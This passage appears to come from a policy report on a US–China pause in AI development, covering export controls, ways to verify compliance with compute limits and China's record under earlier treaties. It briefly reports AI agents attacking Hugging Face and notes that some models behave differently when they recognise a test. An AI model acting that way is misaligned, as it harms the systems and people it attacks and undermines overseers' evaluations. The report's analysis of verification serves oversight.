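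Selling China more chips would be the most dangerous concession. Chinese laboratories and American chip companies would gain, but Anthropic argues that democracies should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up so much faster that deterring it from advancing in secret takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Renting China time on chips in jointly audited data centres would be safer, because the owner could switch them off if China broke the agreement. But China has spent years building its own chip industry so that no foreign owner can do that.

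### Export controls as part of the bargain

In his November essay, Amodei praised the new incident hotline and said the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The Chinese commentators Stan quotes treat that combination as evidence of bad faith.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, blames both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks but keeps expanding sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for technical talks but has not published an agenda for them. Xiao does not require the controls to be lifted before talks, and asks only that governments avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington imposed a new chip rule just before the Shenzhen summit, but Beijing still attended.

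Beijing has been willing to talk under export controls, but it might not accept a limit on AI capability while they remain. The limit would stop both the United States and China from training stronger models, while the controls would also keep China short of chips for everything else.

Washington also has reason to be wary. One ChinaFile contributor reports that critics fear Beijing will use the talks as cover for complaints about export controls, and notes that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led China's delegation in Geneva in 2024. If Washington lifted the controls first and the talks failed, China would keep the chips and the United States would have a shorter lead, and so less room to slow down alone. Even Kokotajlo, whose Plan A is generous to China, said in the August interview that he wanted export controls. He favoured regulating American companies first and then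 inviting China to match the rules.

Amodei is right that the United States should not give up the controls just to get talks started. But Washington cannot trade the controls for anything if it will never lift them, so it would do better to say in advance what would end them. The MIRI draft aims its controls mainly at countries outside the agreement, which suggests that joining could end them. China could receive chips in stages as it brought its data centres under monitoring, and deliveries would stop if it broke the rules. Beijing would object to opening its data centres before receiving much in return, and Washington would object that it could not take back delivered chips. Small first shipments to jointly audited sites would limit what either side could lose.

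### Smaller first steps

Scher and colleagues would reach their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. One such measure could be screening orders for synthetic DNA, in which companies check whether a customer has asked for genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. The ChinaFile contributor sees a small but real chance of agreement on this or on safeguards in AI models, because neither government wants terrorists to use AI to build a biological weapon.

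Xiao also thinks misuse by criminals and terrorists is the most promising place to start. She suggests that the two governments identify critical infrastructure that is off limits and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For failures of the AI systems themselves, she proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to compare methods of testing models before release. Scientists could meet online or in third countries, so that they need not fear that taking part would make future travel harder. The governments could set up emergency contact points in the relevant agencies before a full crisis hotline. Xiao notes that a Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, which was cooperation of a sort.

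These steps are feasible largely because they do not affect the American lead, so their success would reveal little about whether China would accept a pause. A better test would be a common limit on the size of training runs, set somewhat above the largest that either country has done so far. Neither country would have to give anything up on the day of signing. American companies would probably reach the limit first and have to stop there, while Chinese companies could still catch up. China would therefore not have to agree to stay behind, and the United States would have some time to test the checks before it lost its lead.

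The two sides would first have to agree on what to limit. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that American companies have not settled whether a slowdown should apply to what models can do, to compute, or to how companies divide resources between running current models and developing new ones. They also think Beijing's rejection of pacing in September was probably not permanent, and that its position may well change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If it does, China would need fewer concessions, and negotiators could leave out the ones that make a breakout easier.

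## How Chinese compliance could be checked

A common limit on training runs would be worth little to either government unless it could tell whether the other was keeping to it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the RAND think tank, break the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The country's declared training runs and models are what it says they are.
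- Those runs and models obey the agreement's rules.
- The chips in known data centres have done no other large-scale work.
- The country has no hidden data centres, and no scattered chips that it could use together as one.

If all four claims are true, the country cannot have cheated on a large scale, by which Baker and colleagues mean using thousands of high-end chips for months. A government that meant to cheat would look for the claim inspectors were least able to test, so better cameras in declared data centres add little once it is easier to cheat at a secret site.

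MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would give inspectors specific limits to check. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also cap further training of existing models at 10²³ operations, because anyone can download the weights of many strong models and build on them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared site. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

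### Declaring and counting the chips

Each country would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Inspectors would compare the register with what they find on site and with the manufacturers' sales records.

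The register's accuracy depends on the honesty of the government that submits it. A country could leave out a site, or report chips as lost and install them elsewhere. But declaration is an established technique. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic missiles under the 1991 START treaty, and a register of data centres needs no new technology.

Tagging would make it harder to move a declared chip unnoticed. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already use more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, and similar seals could show whether anyone had opened a server rack. Chip makers could also release firmware (the basic software inside a chip) that reports the chip's location, but owners could refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a determined state, so they would rely on the firmware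 mainly against private owners.

Inspectors could also check what enters and leaves a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the perimeter and entrances as highly feasible and less than two years from use. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a close precedent, since it let American and Soviet inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving each other's former missile plants. Gate checks would catch chips being taken out of a declared site, but would not detect chips that were never brought there.

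New chips need to be tracked from the factory onward. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow them through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Tracking is easiest where production is concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

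### Inspecting the sites

Inspectors can check a register only if they can enter the buildings. Under the MIRI draft, they would have continuing access to declared sites, where they could count the chips and look for signs of tampering. Anyone inside a data centre can immediately recognise it by its server racks and cooling equipment, but nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

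The draft allows *challenge inspections* of suspected sites. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. Both the host and the country that asked for the inspection approve the team, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The delay matters less for large sites than for small ones. A hundred H100s fit in about 13 standard servers, which a few people could load into a van. Ten thousand would fill 1,250 servers, and the power and cooling equipment would remain even if the servers were removed.

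Twenty inspections a year are enough if intelligence narrows the search to a few buildings. If 100 buildings were equally suspicious and only one held chips, 20 inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it.

The greater weakness is that the whole Executive Council must agree to a challenge inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the stricter Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state has no right to refuse such an inspection, but no state has ever asked for one. However, Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A refusal would be weaker evidence if the building belonged to an army with other secrets to protect.

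### Confirming what the chips are doing

People could keep using existing models during a pause, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. For permitted training above 10²² operations, the MIRI draft requires the developer to submit all its code and data and an estimate of the operations needed. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list.

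Inspectors would then need evidence that the chips were doing only the approved work. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to get it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's own log of the programs it ran | The most precise account of its work | A supplier could build in a back door, and insecure chips might need replacing |
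| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | Mismatches with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and repeat runs | Power readings, and samples of the declared work that trusted chips repeat | A check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Code or data designed to fool the repeat run, and errors of measurement |

The same percentage error in measurement can hide more computing at a bigger site. If sensors could account for the computing at a 100,000-chip site only to within 1%, 1,000 chips' worth of work could go unnoticed. At 50% use, 1,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days.

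None of the three methods is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade all of them until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing secure features in chips would take two to five years, and hope engineers could then retrofit older chips in a year or two.

Cruder methods are available sooner. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so inspectors could connect the chips with cables too slow for training but fast enough to run models. This would work until someone found a good way to train over slow connections, which is why the draft also bans research on such methods. As a last resort, inspectors could have chips switched off and check that they stayed off. This is reliable, but a pause is tolerable because people can keep using existing models, which they couldn't do with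 the chips off.

Even perfect evidence that nobody was training a model would not rule out progress, because an existing model that is good at AI research could work on its successor's design without a training run. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that models could not yet contribute much in this way. That judgement now looks outdated, since by September 2026 Amodei gave AI's skill at building its successors as his main reason for slowing down.

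### Looking for sites that nobody declared

The search for undeclared sites starts with satellite images. Analysts look for large buildings with substations, transmission lines and unusual heat, and make a list of places to inspect. Ten thousand H100s draw seven megawatts before cooling, about as much as 6,000 average American homes. The technique is mature for large sites, but it fails when the site is small or when the chips are in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Because factories could hide chips this way, Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter.

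Electricity records can narrow the list, but state companies run China's grid, so the figures would come from the government being inspected. Satellite measurements of heat would help check them.

Sales records can reveal smaller sites. Investigators compare the chips that manufacturers sold with the chips that countries declared, and look for any that are missing. The method is simple and ready for use, but investigators lose track of chips that a distributor resells without a record.

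Intelligence agencies already intercept messages, hack networks and recruit agents, and can do so without China's permission. The MIRI draft would forbid countries to obstruct such monitoring or hide sites from it. But nobody can predict how well the monitoring would work, and a government may be unable to prove an accusation to others without exposing its source.

Insiders may be the best source of information about a small site, and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The draft offers informants and their families asylum and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them. It also provides for interviews with researchers, though an official from the researcher's own country may sit in to prevent mistreatment by foreign interviewers. A frightened witness is unlikely to speak freely with that official in the room.

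### How large a hidden site matters

If China hid 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and kept them busy half the time, together they would average 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2.3 days and 10²⁶ in about 231 days. A hundred such chips would take about 231 days to reach 10²⁴.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Satellite images | Power monitoring |
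|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 231 days | 6 years | Somewhat useful | Little use |
| 100 | 231 days | 6 years | 63 years | Little use | Little use |
| 16 | 4 years | 40 years | 396 years | Little use | Little use |

The last two columns give Scher and colleagues' ratings for international inspectors. Their times are half as long as those in the table because they assume the chips calculate at lower precision and so work twice as fast. They rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful at every size in the table. That seems optimistic for whistleblowers, since a site with 100 chips might need only a dozen loyal people.

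Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ operations in eight months and would hold one in 2,000 of the world's chips. Inspectors who had accounted for 99.9% of the chips could still have missed two such sites.

Which row of the table matters depends on what the cheating country wants to achieve. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would breach the draft treaty, but the resulting model would probably not threaten anyone's lead in 2026, since DeepSeek-R1 took four times as many operations. A country trying to overtake a paused rival would probably need between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. To finish within eight months, it would need between 1,000 and 10,000 chips, and satellite detection becomes unreliable at about the lower end of that range. Several small sites could replace a large one only if engineers could train a single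 model across them.

### Why limits on compute weaken

Checks would have to cover smaller and smaller sites over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. The MIRI draft assumes that efficiency improves threefold each year, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the figure at about sixfold.

Training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would take 10,000 hidden chips 231 days. If training became three times as efficient each year, about 1,100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after two years. If it became six times as efficient each year, about 280 could. Anyone could train a model that capable within the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations after about four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one. These figures are pessimistic for a pause that also stopped research,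 since most of the gains come from research.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the company's training, indicating that frontier models already need less computing than outsiders had thought. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

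backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that depends on checking compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, would publish new training methods on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had spoken of "most" models, so its very strongest may have used more.

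A secret Chinese project with 10,000 chips would need training methods as good as Anthropic's to match Claude, and McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. But methods spread through hiring and theft even when they are not published, so negotiators would be unwise to rely on that advantage for long.

Some companies have proposed limits on other measures. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before its final stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool with drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss doesn't reflect gains from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but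 scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

Anthropic would instead combine tests of a finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring with measurements of how much AI contributes to building new AI. These track the danger more closely than a count of operations does. But inspectors can test only models they are given, while a count of chips can suggest that an undisclosed model exists. An agreement with China would therefore still need limits on compute, which the two governments would lower as AI methods improved.

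### Checking restrictions on research

Better methods weaken any limit on compute, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the draft's lead author, lists 28 mechanisms, in four groups, that governments could use to check compliance with such restrictions.

| Purpose | Number | Examples | Gaps he admits |
|---|---|---|---|
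| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Watching declared laboratories | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors may be unable to confirm that the AI saw all the code and judged it properly |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, screening of what people ask models to do | They cover only monitored chips, and users can disguise their work |
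| Keeping capabilities from spreading | 3 | Security for algorithms, data and models that can do AI research | Company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state |

Some of these checks could start immediately. To encourage whistleblowers, Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Laboratories could also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. This would be cheap, but he thinks it would fail against a highly competent adversary.

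If a model's abilities rose more than its declared training could explain, that would be a reason to investigate. It would not be proof of a violation, because researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities from its training, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

The most valuable check may be to review the code of training runs on large declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still invent a new method, but it could not use it on those clusters without showing it to inspectors. To use it secretly, the team would also need a large hidden site, which is easier to find than a few researchers.

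Inventing new AI methods is very hard to detect. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which about half of the innovations had taken less computing power than eight H100s provide, or about 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s at half use could perform that many operations in three days. The cluster would be half the size that owners must declare under the draft, and the run would be a tenth of the size that must be supervised. Scher knows of no reliable way to find all such clusters.

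Many methods that work in small experiments fail at large scale, and some bring large benefits only in very large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. He thinks such dependence on scale would do little to slow AI companies that are automating their own research. It would probably be a bigger obstacle for a hidden team with 100 chips, which could not run the large tests at all.

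For now, people are easier to monitor than small computing clusters. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough to interview. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. But if AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will need only chips and a capable model, and few people will be able to inform on it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects them to become more dangerous as AI does more of the research.

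His paper leaves open which research an agreement should ban. It also warns that governments could misuse the same methods for surveillance and political repression. This is a serious concern in China, where police already use AI to look for people who might organise.

### Where China is harder to check

*Domestic chips.* American officials can ask Nvidia where its chips went, but Huawei's sales records are in China. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors spot-check such records, though Beijing could order a company to falsify them. Inspectors at the factories could estimate output independently by multiplying the number of silicon wafers by the number of chips on each and the share that work. If Chinese factories made 500,000 AI chips a year, a 2% error could hide 10,000. Many Chinese chips are weaker than an H100, so a secret site would need more of them and use more power, making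 it easier to detect by satellite.

*Smuggled chips.* Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. If there were a million and investigators found 90% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for ten hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Many of the owners may be ordinary companies that would declare their chips if they lost nothing by doing so. The draft would let governments buy the chips, or house them in monitored sites where the owners could keep using them. Washington would probably also have to promise not to punish the owners for breaking its export rules.

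Chinese companies can train models on chips in other countries, as Alibaba reportedly did in Malaysia. These sites would be easier for the United States to check than those in China, because the chips are outside Beijing's control and often came from American suppliers. If the host country has joined the agreement, inspectors can monitor the data centre regardless of who rents it. Checking is harder when the host has not joined, or when a customer splits a training run among several data centres under different company names.

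*Military and state laboratories.* The MIRI draft allows fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Neither the Chinese nor the American military would accept much more inspection than that, but a government would most naturally put a secret project at these sites, and the automated checks are still immature. Inspectors could perhaps confirm the number of chips and the power they draw without learning what the military uses them for. That would rule out a large undeclared cluster in the building, but not a banned training run on declared chips.

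*Secrecy law.* China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. In 2023 legislators widened the legal definition of espionage to cover documents and data related to national security. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a hidden data centre could therefore face prosecution for espionage. The MIRI draft would oblige Beijing to protect such whistleblowers, but they would have to trust the government they were accusing to do so. Asylum would help only those who could leave the country with their families.

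Inspection in China is still possible. Beijing has accepted international inspections of its chemical plants for more than two decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The state could also order companies to open their data centres with little risk of a court challenge. That power would speed up honest compliance but also make organised concealment easier. Foreign inspectors should therefore give most weight to evidence that Beijing does not control, such as satellite images, foreign suppliers' records and their own governments' intelligence.

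### What American laboratories would have to open

Beijing would want to check on American companies in the same ways, and those companies have more secrets to lose. Under the MIRI draft, China would learn the location of every American cluster above the 16-chip limit. Chinese officials could interview American researchers and place auditors in laboratories such as OpenAI's. A Chinese inspector could refuse permission for any American training run above 10²² operations. The technical body that administers the treaty would pass everything it received to both governments unfiltered, so Beijing would receive anything a company told the inspectors.

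American companies are only beginning to open up to evaluators of their own choosing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. In an early case, METR's evaluators saw confidential material for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

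That arrangement works only for readers who trust METR. Chinese officials would want to see the evidence themselves, but they represent the developers Anthropic least wants to accelerate. Scher proposes letting an AI system review the code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Both governments would then have to trust the reviewing system, and neither would accept one the other had built alone.

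Washington has also been reluctant to accept inspections that it asks of others. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If Congress wrote the same exception into a law on AI, China would demand one too.

Checking a full pause would expose fewer company secrets than checking pacing would. If companies were still allowed to train stronger models at a limited speed, inspectors would need to study the newest code and data to see whether each run kept within the rules. If nobody were allowed to train such models, inspectors would mainly need to confirm that the large clusters were running existing models or were switched off. They could do much of that with chip counts, slow network cables and power readings, without reading a laboratory's most valuable code.

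## What would make a Chinese commitment believable

Inspections can show whether China is keeping its promise today, but a government that has paused its own companies' AI work must also judge whether China will want to keep the promise next year. Two guides are China's conduct under earlier agreements and how much it could gain by cheating before anyone responded.

### How China has kept earlier promises

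China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, promising to destroy any chemical weapons and to let international inspectors into its chemical plants. It admitted to a small past weapons programme and destroyed the production sites. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports 710 inspections up to March 2025 (*The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025). China has more declared and inspected industrial sites than any other member, according to a 2023 document from the OPCW, the treaty's inspection body.

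American officials doubted China's declaration for years. NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, a profile by a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, reports that in 2001 the State Department believed China had an active offensive research programme and possibly a hidden stockpile. By 2011 the department accepted that China had described its past programme accurately. In 2025 it said China appeared to be breaking the convention through research on drug-based agents and toxins (The Washington Times, 2025). The dispute has moved from factories to laboratories, where inspectors find it harder to tell what is going on, and a joint AI pause would have the same weakness.

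*Ozone.* Under the Montreal Protocol, all countries had to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. Governments report their own production, and according to those reports it had ended. But by 2013 the amount of the gas in the air was falling more slowly than scientists expected. They combined wind models with air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan, and traced much of the extra gas to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the sampling networks, puts emissions from eastern China at about 7,200 tonnes a year in 2008–2012, 15,000 in 2014–2017 and 5,000 in 2019.

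Emissions fell after scientists announced the problem in 2018. Factories making insulating foam probably used the gas, and nobody has shown that Beijing ordered its production. The case is encouraging because foreign instruments detected the breach without China's permission, and the breach then largely ended. But it took about five years to become known, and a country that cheated on an AI pause might need less than a year to achieve its aim.

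A newer ozone case has gone less well. China reported that from 2018 it was destroying 99.8% of the HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, that its refrigerant plants create as a by-product. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) found that air samples implied emissions of about 4,600 tonnes from eastern China alone in 2021, while China reported about 1,100 tonnes for the whole country. Other industrial sources could explain a little of the gap. Emissions from eastern China did fall by about 30% between 2018 and 2023, so China was making progress while overstating it.

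In September 2015, shortly after Washington threatened sanctions, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported far fewer intrusions by groups based in China, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, so the promise cannot explain all of it. In late 2018 a senior American intelligence official said that China had broken the promise, and prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's security ministry with a long hacking campaign against technology companies. The promise had no inspectors, and its wording left room for argument about whether a theft was commercial or ordinary spying. This is the case closest in subject to an AI agreement, but it is a poor model for one.

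*Nuclear testing.* China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and stopped testing that year, after 45 explosions. It has never ratified the treaty, though it officially supports bringing it into force (*How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The United States has not ratified it either. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026).

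In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. China called the accusation groundless. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can reliably identify explosions of 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but it had recorded only two far weaker tremors, 12 seconds apart. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports that a Norwegian seismology foundation could neither confirm nor refute the claim. In rock, a cavity can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-tonne test could pass for one of 10 to 20 tonnes. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but that requires nine more countries to ratify it. The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* adds that Washington's own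 compliance reports had not listed the event.

AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that China suspended arms-control talks in 2024 because of a dispute over Taiwan. It was still publicly rejecting negotiations on a nuclear treaty with the United States and Russia in February 2026, the article says, when the last treaty limiting those two countries' forces expired. At Shenzhen in November, China agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. According to IANS's *Trump says China agreed to nuclear-risk talks* (2026), Trump said Beijing had resisted such talks because its arsenal was much smaller. Feng argues in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (2026) that Beijing gains concessions by offering to talk and threatening to stop.

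Beijing has kept its commitments best where the rule was clear and foreigners could check compliance. Breaches have tended to involve private companies, as with CFC-11, or activities that a government can plausibly deny, as with hacking. Likewise, a congressional report described in The Washington Times (2026) found that the Chinese government had stopped direct involvement in nuclear proliferation but that Chinese companies kept selling sensitive goods. Rogue companies would be a smaller problem in a pause, because few Chinese companies can train a frontier model and the state watches them closely.

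None of these agreements required China to stop building something it considered central to its future power. The halt to nuclear testing came closest. China stopped after 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000, and accepted a permanent disadvantage in test data. But it first finished the series of tests it was running, and it could keep building warheads.

### The American record, seen from Beijing

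The United States has also left agreements, sometimes when the other side was complying. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran, to which China was also a party, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. It left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating, and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in 2020. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists the intermediate-range and Open Skies treaties among the abandoned treaties that had made the security environment more predictable. The United States has also left the Paris climate agreement twice.

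Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that an American promise lasts only until the next election. Senate approval would help less than it seems to, because the Senate approved both missile treaties and presidents later ended them without another vote.

Finke assumes that neither country could switch off the other's chips and concludes that the main reason to comply would be the damage a violation did to a country's reputation. Finke adds that reputation matters more while states still gain a lot from trading with one another. The damage may be modest, since other governments kept signing new agreements with Washington after the United States withdrew from earlier ones. Neither country should rely on the other's fear of a bad reputation to protect it during a pause.

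### Costly signals

A *costly signal* is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said, because bluffing would do it too much harm. Some signals require an immediate sacrifice, such as scrapping a weapon. Others harm the government only if it breaks its word, such as a public promise that it would be embarrassed at home to break. Xi's speech on human control required little sacrifice, and breaking its word would do the government little harm, so in the earlier example the speech raised an observer's estimate of China's willingness only from 20% to about 24%.

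China could take several steps before any treaty that would tell outsiders more.

| Act | What China would give up | How outsiders could confirm it | How a bluffer could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare all large AI clusters | Secrecy about how many chips it has and where | Satellite images and suppliers' sales records | Omit small or military sites |
| Admit foreign evaluators to a leading laboratory | Some trade secrets, and control over bad news | The evaluators' own reports | Offer a weaker model or a minor company |
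| Cap the size of training runs by law | Stronger models, once companies reach the cap | The published law, and penalties for breaking it | Set the cap too high to matter, or exempt state projects |
| Delay a flagship model for safety reasons | Sales and prestige | Idle chips and a stated test the model must pass | Blame safety for a shortage of chips |

The legal cap would be the most informative, provided it covered models that companies keep in-house, which China's present rules exempt. Suppose a government willing to pause had a 40% chance of passing such a law, and an unwilling one 5%. If the law passed, the same observer would raise the estimated chance that China was willing from 20% to about 67%.

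China has changed its domestic law before with results that foreigners could see. In 2019, after American complaints, it placed all fentanyl-type drugs under control as a class. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from incoming shipments had come from China. Since the 2019 change, the State Department has found almost none arriving directly, according to Congressional Research Service (2026), although the trade continued by other routes. An AI cap might likewise move work elsewhere, for instance to rented data centres abroad, so it would have to cover a company's work wherever it is done.

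A delayed model is the weakest signal of the four. Companies delay models for many reasons, and outsiders could not have told from Z.AI's missed release in November whether the company was being careful or had run short of chips. If a willing government had a 30% chance of ordering a visible delay, and a delay had a 20% chance of happening anyway under an unwilling one, the estimate would rise only to 27%. It would rise further if the company left its chips idle and satellites detected the drop in heat.

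China's best first step is probably to declare its computing clusters. It could do so without waiting for a treaty, American intelligence could check most of the declaration, and a false one would hurt China once exposed. Washington could declare its own clusters the same day. Beijing would also look for American commitments that a future president could not easily undo, such as an act of Congress applying the same cap to American companies.

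### Gan's agreement game

Even a sincere government might change its mind if it could cheat safely. Gan, whose model of a follower catching up with a paused leader gave the 12-month estimate, uses game theory to work out when a joint pause would hold between two countries that are both tempted to cheat.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, they share the cost of monitoring, and each then chooses to pause or secretly advance. Gan values national survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and the countries split control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing by 0.2. If both pause, for example, each country has a 90% chance of getting 3 (1 for survival and 2 for its half of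 control), minus 0.2, for an expected payoff of 2.5.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring lowers the expected payoff from cheating only if a country that discovers it would respond. That country gets 1.0 from restarting its own programme and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so its threat to restart is believable. A country that advances secretly gets 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and 3.2 if it doesn't. Cheating is therefore no better than honest cooperation, which gives 2.5, once the chance of discovery in time reaches about 32% (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5).

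How intense the monitoring must be depends on the *response window*, the time between the start of a secret advance and the point when a response would come too late. Gan sets the follower's window equal to its catch-up time. If monitoring finds a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

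Each country will accept monitoring only if it costs no more than the country gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5. Gan sets the cost to each at 27 times *m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 0.0556. At that maximum, deterrence works only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a cheating country could catch up faster than that, the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

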